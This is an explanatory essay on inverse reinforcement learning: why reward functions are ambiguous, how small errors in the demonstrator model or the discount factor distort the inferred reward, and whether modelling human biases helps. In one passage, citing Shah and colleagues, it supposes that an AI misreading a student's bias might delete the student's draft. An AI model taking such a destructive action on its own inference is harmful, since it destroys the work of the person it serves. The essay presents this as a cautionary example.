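Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the corner on the way to the far café has a potential of 10 while every other place has 0. Arriving at the corner then adds 9 to the woman's reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 at the time of arrival, and the two cancel. A woman who likes reaching the corner and dislikes leaving it therefore behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about it.

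Another such change, redistribution over next states, alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose the pavement is closed one time in a hundred when she walks north. Adding 99 points for finding it closed and subtracting 1 point for getting through changes the average by 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so she acts the same despite the large added reward for finding the pavement closed. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward, because they don't affect the average.

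Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, does not change what an optimal demonstrator does. It does affect a Boltzmann demonstrator whose β is fixed, because doubling her rewards makes her choices as reliable as doubling β would. Changing a single reward can also leave an optimal demonstrator's behaviour the same. If the far café is already her best choice, raising the value of its coffee from 8 points to 800 does not change what she does, so her behaviour does not show whether she would walk one more block for it or a hundred.

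| Change to the reward function | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator (known β) or causal-entropy demonstrator (known α) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Redistribution over next states | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Positive scaling | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions best | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |

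Skalse and Abate also proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. A noisy demonstrator of either kind therefore reveals her whole ranking of policies, while an optimal one, except in trivial cases such as a single state with two actions, reveals only which policies are best.

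### When the ambiguity does harm

The ambiguity left by a noisy demonstrator is harmless if an assistant uses the learned reward in the same environment and with the same discount factor, because every reward that fits the behaviour then ranks policies the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an extreme example. For a causal-entropy demonstrator with α = 1, the logarithm of her own action probabilities, log π(a | s), is a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly. Suppose she walks to the far café on 73% of mornings and to the near one on 27%. The logarithms, −0.31 and −1.31, differ by 1 point, which is also the true gap under hypothesis H2, where the trips are worth 5 and 4. The paper proves that any reward that fits gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities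 and discount factor stay the same.

But those logarithms only restate how often she chose each café. They don't separate how much she likes the coffee from how much she minds the walk, so if roadworks double the distance to the far café, its score is still 1 point higher. This is a serious limitation, because the main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is to handle new circumstances.

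Starting the person from a different place never matters, because reward functions that agree from one starting point agree from all of them. Changing how the world responds to her actions can matter. In a town where the pavement is closed 2% of the time, the secret delight in closures is worth 0.02 × 99 − 0.98 × 1 = 1 point for every attempt to walk north. If she instead got 9,900 points for a closure and −100 for getting through, the delight would have been just as invisible in the old town, but in the new one it would be worth 100 points an attempt, far more than any coffee.

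Changing the discount factor γ has a similar effect on shaping. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the reward for arriving at the corner and the cost of leaving it no longer cancel. They differ by (0.9 − 0.89) × Φ, which is 0.1 points if the potential Φ is 10 and 100 points if it is 10,000. Because the observer has no evidence about the size of Φ, no change in γ is small enough to be safe.

Skalse and Abate turned this into a general theorem, using a measure of the distance between two reward functions. The measure removes differences due to shaping and redistribution, scales both functions to the same size and takes half the straight-line distance between them. It is 0 for reward functions that rank all policies identically and 1 for exact opposites. They proved that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret from following one function when the other is true, as a share of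 everything at stake. They also showed that, whatever behaviour the observer has seen, some pairs of reward functions compatible with it are almost exact opposites by this measure once the dynamics change at all. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next.

Economists handle the problem by fixing part of the reward in advance. Rust's model of engine replacement sets the reward of a reference action to zero, and the rest then follows from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a looser condition, that the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In medicine, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using historical outcomes under standard care as the reference. Any such assumption picks out one reward function, but that function is the demonstrator's own only if the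 assumption is true of her. Observing her in several environments can also narrow the set of possible reward functions.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise definition of what it means for a model to tolerate an error. Let f be the assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and g the rule the demonstrator really follows. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R_H for which

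f(R_H) = g(R\*),

where R\* is the true one. In other words, R_H would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed rule were correct. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R_H is equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can account for any policy g produces, and that f would find an equivalent reward if it were correct. "Equivalent" can mean having the same best policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order.

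The optimal-demonstrator model tolerates no misspecification on either standard. An optimal demonstrator behaves identically under two reward functions exactly when they have the same best policies. So if a real person departs from the optimum under her true reward, the learner must infer a reward function with different best actions. On the stricter standard, the model fails even when the demonstrator is optimal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the model still tolerates no misspecification when the allowed error is below some threshold, so accepting an approximate answer helps only if that error is fairly large.

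The Boltzmann model tolerates a wider range of demonstrators if the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies. It is then robust to exactly those demonstrators who take every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability. Their mistakes need not follow the exponential formula. Suppose a woman would be happier at the near café but sometimes goes to the far one out of habit. If she goes to the far café on four mornings out of ten, an observer using the Boltzmann model still concludes correctly that the near café is better for her. If she goes there on six, the observer concludes the opposite, and more data only strengthens that mistaken conclusion.

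If the whole ranking of policies has to be right, β is the only part of the Boltzmann model that can be wrong. The whole ranking matters when the best option becomes unavailable. In a town with a third café, a habit could lead an assistant to rank her favourite first but reverse the order of the other two, and it would then send her to the wrong one when the favourite is shut. The true β may depend on what she wants, so she may be more careful when the stakes are high overall, but it must be the same in every state. Someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home does not meet this condition.

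The causal-entropy model similarly preserves the whole ranking if α is wrong, but not under any other error. An observer also can't safely use one noisy model in place of the other. A causal-entropy demonstrator sometimes takes an inferior action more often than the best one, as in the train example, and a Boltzmann observer would infer from the direct train's popularity that it is better.

A good fit to the data does not rule out these errors. Any policy that takes every action with positive probability is the Boltzmann policy of some reward function, so a Boltzmann model can fit perfectly even when it is the wrong model of the demonstrator.

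A wrong value for β, the demonstrator's reliability, does much less harm than other errors because it only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for a causal-entropy demonstrator, the inferred reward is the true one multiplied by the ratio of her real reliability to the assumed one. The paper also bounds how far her behaviour falls short of the best under the assumed model, and this bound grows with the square of the mismatch.

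With little data, however, a wrong β can change a decision, as it did for the robot that saw a single trip to the far café. Even with unlimited data, rescaling is harmless in new circumstances only if it applies to the whole reward. Suppose the observer already knows how much she dislikes walking and wants to infer only the value of the far café's coffee, which is really 8. Her β is 1, so she goes there 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 0.5 needs the far café to have a larger advantage to explain that figure, and so infers a value of 9. This does no harm at first, because the far café is still the right choice. Then a detour makes the walk there 1.5 points worse. The far trip is now worth 3.5 points to her and the near one 4, but the observer values the far trip at 4.5 and sends her there.

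### A slightly wrong discount factor or map

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that the standard models cannot guarantee the correct optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Their later work proved that a nearly correct value does not guarantee a nearly correct answer either, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would and left the question open. The distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be 0.5 or more, on a scale where 1 means opposite, however close the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are to the real ones.

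Suppose, for example, that the woman discounts at 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer can't distinguish between reward functions that differ by shaping at 0.89, and so could choose one with an enormous potential, such as the 10,000 at the corner. At her real discount factor that potential no longer cancels, and it outweighs what she cares about. Judging the result at 0.89 doesn't help, because two women whose rewards differ by shaping at 0.9 behave identically but need different plans at 0.89. The argument assumes only that shaping and redistribution leave the demonstrator model's behaviour unchanged, so better models of human error are likely to have the same problem. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, since researchers usually choose a discount factor arbitrarily and often can't tell afterwards which one produced a given policy.

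Skalse and Abate also proved a related result about small changes to the policy itself, such as errors from estimating it with a finite sample. At β = 1, a woman who is almost indifferent between the cafés, with the far one better by 0.01 points, goes to the far one on 50.25% of mornings. If the observer estimates 49.75% instead, the observer would infer the opposite preference. No continuous demonstrator model, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, can rule this out. But Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on reward functions that express almost no preference, and that it would be natural to exclude these.

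That caveat does not cover the results on discounting and dynamics, which rely on very large hidden rewards. But those results also describe what can happen when any reward function is allowed, and an observer may have good reason to rule many reward functions out. Skalse and Abate give the example of an observer who knows that the true reward is attached to a single transition, in which case a wrong discount factor cannot change which policies are best. Similarly, if the true reward belongs to some restricted set with 95% probability, the learner searches within that set, and the model is robust there, then the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one with at least 95% probability. How much protection a realistic restriction would give is still unknown.

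### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues consider a reward function that depends on a few unknown numbers, the parameters θ. The learner picks the values that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as the model gives too little probability to what the person does. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

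Hong and colleagues first show that a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as one likes, in every state and under every reward function. The parameters inferred from the demonstrations still have more than half of the largest possible squared error. This result does not rely on unlikely demonstrations, because each recorded action is the one this demonstrator is most likely to take.

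In Hong and colleagues' illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her reward depends on a parameter θ, and is higher for low numbers when θ is near 0 and for high numbers when θ is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann rule, except that when θ is very close to 0 she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the number 1. The interval is so narrow that it hardly affects her overall behaviour, but if the observer's only record is that she picked 1, the observer will infer that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to fall exactly on the recorded actions and the person would have to find almost identical actions far less attractive.

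Their positive result requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once a rising parameter has started to make an action less likely, a further rise cannot make it more likely again. If both the real and the assumed policy have this property, then

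E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)],

where θ\* and π\* are the true parameters and policy, and θ̃ and π̃ are the inferred parameters and the assumed policy. The left side is an average over the sets of demonstrations she might produce. The right side is an average over the states she actually visits, under her true reward, so errors about situations she never enters cost nothing. As the bound is on the squared error, guaranteeing half the error takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

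For a person with a wrong picture of the world or an unusual discount factor, they also bound the divergence itself:

| Source of error | Bound on the average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Wrong transition probabilities | 2·A·R_max·Δ / (1 − γ)² |
| Wrong discount factor | 2·A·R_max·\|γ̃ − γ\*\| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)) |

Here A is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the largest total difference between the real and assumed transition probabilities for any action. Both bounds shrink to zero as the error does, which is the opposite of what Skalse and Abate found, but they are loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, roughly the values in Hong and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the bound for wrong transition probabilities is 75,000 × Δ. An error of one percentage point would make it too large to be useful.

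The case for optimism therefore rests mostly on the experiments. In three small gridworlds, a simulated agent could go past lava that would trap it to reach a distant goal worth 3 points, or go to a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed the agent was noisily optimal. In one test the agent underestimated how often it would slip, and took dangerous routes to the goal. In another it was short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. As either bias grew, the error in the goal's inferred value rose gradually.

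Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's horizontal position from demonstrations by simulated pilots, who either misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways or had not finished learning the game.

They then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-optimal flying would tend to infer the wrong position for the pad. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into the assumed model, the error in the pad's inferred position fell steadily. This shows that a more accurate model helps, but not how to get one, since the improvement came from mixing in the behaviour that the model was meant to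 explain.

The theorem's main weakness is its log-concavity condition, and Hong and colleagues themselves give an example where it fails. In a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, moving up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which violates the condition. A good planner values an action by the best plan it leaves open, so a similar reversal can occur wherever one step leads towards two different goals. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing it.

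### Why both results can be true

The two groups measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be misleading. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it a long way but changes no decision, while a tiny reward function and its negative are very close together but recommend opposite choices. For the nearly indifferent coffee drinker, the far café's true advantage is 0.01 and the inferred one is −0.01, so the squared error is a negligible 0.0004. On Skalse and Abate's measure the error is 1, the maximum, because the observer has her preference exactly backwards. If she followed the inferred preference, she would lose the whole benefit of choosing correctly, but that is only 0.01 points.

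Hong and colleagues bounded the error in the reward parameters because they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing where the reward would be used. Even a small disagreement between two reward functions will cause a large loss in some new environment. Their result therefore gives no guarantee about performance, which matters most, and they name better measures of reward similarity as future work.

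Skalse and Abate also ask whether a model works for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues consider one true reward function and average over the states the demonstrator tends to visit. For the worst case, however, Hong and colleagues prove a theorem as discouraging as any of Skalse and Abate's results.

The most important difference, however, is that Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine the reward parameters uniquely, and treat ambiguity as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases, and their results on discounting show why ambiguity is hard to separate from errors in the assumed model. A slightly wrong discount factor does great damage because the observer can explain the discrepancy with an enormous hidden potential. That could not happen in the gridworlds, where the goal's value was the only unknown and a wrong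 discount factor could only raise or lower it. Strong log-concavity also rules out hidden potentials, because reward functions that differ by shaping would fit the data equally well, whereas a strongly log-concave likelihood has only one peak.

Which result applies depends on how much of the reward the observer already knows. Hong and colleagues describe the situation of an engineer who wants to know how a driver trades time against tolls and is right that little else matters. Someone trying to learn what a person values in general is much closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe, although a sensible observer would dismiss a reward function that assigns 10,000 points to a street corner. Neither theory gives the typical error for a flexible reward function with a realistic prior, so we may need experiments to find it. Skalse and Abate cite simulations by Lawrence Chan and colleagues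 in which wrong models of human bias led to large errors and better models reduced them.

### Options the demonstrator never had

An observer with a correct model of how people choose can still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

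Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four gridworlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and a robot interpreted it using its own list of her available routes. The researchers drew both sets of routes at random, 24 pairs for each kind of mismatch, and measured regret relative to a robot that had the correct list. Negative regret means that the robot did better with the wrong list.

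| Was the best route really open to her? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she did not have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

Most mistakes made no difference, and the median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In those cases the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot's list left out her worse options and included better ones she never had, so her choice looked like the worst available, and the robot concluded that she wanted long walks through lava. This complete reversal cannot happen if the robot's list contains all her real options and she had more than one, because at least one option on the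 list is then worse than the one she took.

A proof by Freedman and colleagues explains the symmetry between the first two rows. The expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each pair of lists is as likely one way round as the other, because swapping the lists turns every harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. This is reassuring only if mistakes are symmetric, but human oversights tend to run in one direction. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people naturally take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also considered one route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this extra route produced a regret of 0.666.

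Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst reversals less likely. This is sensible advice for avoiding catastrophes, but it does not prevent ordinary errors like the one the robot made in the peanut example.

The opposite problem arises when the demonstrator saw something the record leaves out. A doctor may choose an unusual treatment because the patient looks pale, a detail nobody entered in the database. The choice then looks like a mistake or evidence of a strange preference. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation, and the observer has reason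 to check the records before inferring what the doctor wants.

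## Does modelling known human errors improve the inference?

If a wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to inferring the wrong goal, an obvious remedy is to model the mistakes that psychologists have documented. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the possible gain with Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work or wait. If she works, she loses 1 point immediately and later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows about the 1-point loss and has to infer R. Alice waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

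Steinhardt and Evans used two models to infer Alice's preferences from this record. The first assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random Boltzmann errors. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the task wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally did the task, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because the model could explain the whole record only if Alice acts largely at random. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which makes people overvalue whatever is immediate, and it never assigned a high probability to R being less than 1.

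### Why Alice waits

A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. If k is 1, a reward loses half its value when it is a day away, but only a further sixth of its original value when it is two days away. Suppose that R is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. She faces the same comparison each morning and keeps putting it off until the ninth day, the last on which she can work. She works then because 0.25 is more than the zero she would get from not working.

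Without discounting, the task is worth about 1.5 points on any day, and the small penalty for delay makes the first day best. An optimal agent therefore does the task immediately or never, so an observer who assumes optimality interprets each day of waiting as a sign of indifference. If the discounter with k = 1 waits until the last day to do the task, R must be between 2 and 3. She would never do it if R were lower, and would do it immediately if R were higher.

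This inference relies on the observer knowing that the work carries a penalty of 1 point every day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, studied a person whose net benefit from doing a task varies randomly from day to day. They proved that she becomes more likely to do the task as the deadline approaches, if she hasn't done it already. They also proved that any record with this pattern fits any degree of impatience, including none, for some distribution of daily benefits.

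For example, suppose Alice doesn't discount, but the penalty for working is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 points on a given day. She sensibly waits for an easy day and becomes less choosy as time runs out. Her chance of working is 16% on the first day, 50% on the eighth if she gets that far, and 100% on the ninth, which is the last. Even without any bias, she leaves the task until the last day about 7% of the time. *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* gives numerical examples in which adding more deadlines doesn't solve the problem. The observer who allowed for discounting avoided a serious mistake about Alice, but could not have told from her delays alone that discounting was the cause.

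### Temptation or a false belief?

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a method that infers preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In their model, a person who considers an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, expects it to be worth

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where U is her utility, s′ is the next state and a′ is what she expects to do there. A "naive" person expects her future self to weigh things as she does now. A "sophisticated" person knows that her future self will start again from a delay of zero and be just as impatient. Both then choose by the Boltzmann rule. The observer starts with a prior over her utilities, her beliefs about the world, k, the amount of noise and whether she is naive, sophisticated or not a discounter at all, and updates everything at once.

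Evans and colleagues applied the method to people looking for lunch in a small simulated town. One person sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch was closer to where she started. The observer concludes that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts once they are close. A sophisticated person with similar tastes takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop.

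That longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but no evidence if she knew it was closed. An observer who doesn't know which she believed can't rule out that she wanted noodles and found the door locked.

In one example, a person chooses doughnuts on two outings and takes the long route to the café on a third. An observer without a model of temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the third outing as noise. The method of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, even though she went there less often.

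Evans and colleagues had no record of anyone's true preferences, so they tested the method against human judgement. They showed 120 participants two outings suggesting that a person liked the café, followed by either the naive or the sophisticated route. The highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation and avoiding it. In a second experiment, 31 participants explained the naive route and 40 the sophisticated one, without seeing the earlier outings or being told what the person knew. The method's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both cases. In a third experiment, 50 participants saw the three outings, and 54% thought that the person preferred the café.

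That last result is weaker evidence than its closeness to 0.59 suggests, because 54% of 50 people is a split of 27 to 23. It does show that people don't simply count visits. Agreement with human judges also can't establish that an inference is correct, because the judges rely on their own normative assumptions about what counts as a temptation. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard of comparison.

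The problem of false beliefs extends beyond the closed-restaurant example. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug that doesn't work. She may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords could appear to enjoy resetting them. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that a person judging a robot's behaviour may also give feedback that misrepresents what she wants if she is mistaken about how its actions work. Inferring beliefs as well as preferences makes the model more realistic but allows more explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe could infer players' beliefs only because the rules of the game already determined the reward.

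Even a correct model of a person's impatience may not reveal which policy is best for her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person for whom buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so she buys the membership. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Whether she should exercise or go home depends on which of these valuations should count, and her behaviour doesn't show which one. Skalse and Abate also proved that observers who know exactly how such a person discounts still can't, in general, infer enough about her reward to identify the optimal policy. They can infer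 the whole ranking of policies if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and discounts exponentially.

Inference is more likely to succeed when people differ only in how far ahead they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but discount future rewards exponentially at different, unknown rates, and finds that observers can often identify both the rates and the reward function.

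### When mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased demonstrator is often easier to learn from than a perfect one, provided the observer understands the bias. They used simulated people because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases or check her true reward function.

Their simulations start from the Bellman update, a standard way of computing the best policy. It begins with a guess at the value V of each state and improves the guess repeatedly:

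V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV_old(s′)].

The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this calculation.

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | An average that favours better actions | Random errors (Boltzmann) |
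| Transition probabilities | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| Transition probabilities | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Large amounts count for less, and losses have their own weight | Insensitivity to scale, loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | The largest reward matters more than the total | Neglect of duration |
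| Discounting | A lower γ, a limit of h steps, or a hyperbolic curve | Short-sightedness |

In 20 small random environments, the observer knew the exact bias and had to pick the true reward function from 64 candidates. With enough data, the observer did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfectly rational one for at least some setting of every bias except the distorted rewards. A strong optimist was the most informative demonstrator, followed by one with the reverse of the illusion of control, who treated all possible outcomes as almost equally likely.

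Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward function than rational behaviour, because a perfect planner often does the same thing under different reward functions. In one gridworld, a rational person always goes around a hole in the ice to reach a prize worth 4, whether a nearer prize is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer prize if it is worth anything, which reveals whether she values it. Chan and colleagues measured this with mutual information, which is how much an observer can learn about the reward from a policy. They proved that in some environments an observer can learn everything about the reward from a biased policy but nothing from a rational one. Random Boltzmann errors can have the same effect.

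Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, but more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true reward weights | Normalised return from the inferred reward |
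|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The probabilities are derived from the log loss that Chan and colleagues report for a Bayesian method, while the last two columns come from a different algorithm. With seven steps, the Bayesian observer did no better than guessing among the four. In the last column, the most accurate weights did not produce the best driving, and even very inaccurate weights produced fairly good driving, so good performance is weak evidence of a correct reward.

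These benefits disappear if the observer has the wrong model. Observers who treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior. In the gridworld, for instance, a short-sighted person may take the nearer prize because she hasn't noticed the better one, and a Boltzmann observer concludes that she finds the two about equally attractive. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

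An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, an observer that was given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a planning limit and a low discount factor (γ), also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. But all these observers had a short list of candidate rewards that included the true one, which makes the task much easier than learning what a person values in general.

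### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and an AI that assumes the wrong one can act against what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting, a bias towards immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. An AI trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

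Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator model itself, using a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, they needed extra assumptions. For both of their methods, they assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. Someone who always pursues the opposite of her reward function would also fit this description, so they added a further assumption to each method.

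One method assumes that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain her behaviour in 1,000 others. The other method assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour in 8,000 gridworlds.

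Both methods were tested on twelve simulated demonstrators: an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum reward. The last column gives the results when the network is replaced with an exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

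| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes Boltzmann | Bias learned from known rewards | Bias learned from near-optimality | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
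| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the network planned poorly, which lowered its score. When the demonstrator was optimal, a network trained to plan optimally scored 87.3% and an exact planner scored 98.1%, though both correctly assumed an optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from poor planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That holds for all six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner beat both learning methods even when its assumption was slightly wrong. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner often did far worse than the learning methods. An exact planner that also allowed for noise might have done well on both groups, but Shah and colleagues didn't report one.

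The paper's appendix has some of the clearest evidence that a method can predict a demonstrator's moves well without inferring the right goal. Each method had to predict the demonstrator's next move after the gridworld's walls had changed but its rewards had not. When the demonstrator was optimal, the method that assumed near-optimality was right 63.6% of the time. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the same network was right 72.4% of the time, but acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Presumably, when a network and a reward function are trained together, the inferred rewards can end up producing the right moves only with that network. The exact planner predicted just 25.7% of moves, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum. Many gridworld states have several equally good moves, so knowing the demonstrator's goal doesn't always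 reveal the next move.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way throughout, but people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this variation into the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* and tested it on data from two tasks. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road with traffic. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway.

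Kim and colleagues started from adversarial IRL, in which one network learns a reward by learning to distinguish people's moves from those of a simulated agent, while the agent learns to earn that reward. They replaced the single agent with several that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. Each agent uses a learned estimate of the reward beyond its last step. Another network sets each agent's weight in each state.

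| Method | Learns a reward? | Correct predictions, pedestrians | Correct predictions, drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | Yes | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | Yes | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each attempt | Yes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies by state | Yes | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation | No | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | No | 48.5% | 79.4% |

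The figures are for road layouts and traffic scenarios that Kim and colleagues kept out of the training data. Letting the depth vary from state to state clearly helped, since the method that fixed it within each attempt did worse with the same number of parameters. But direct imitation, which does not model what people want, predicted better than any of the methods that learn a reward. A simple rule based on time to collision also predicted better than those methods on the highway.

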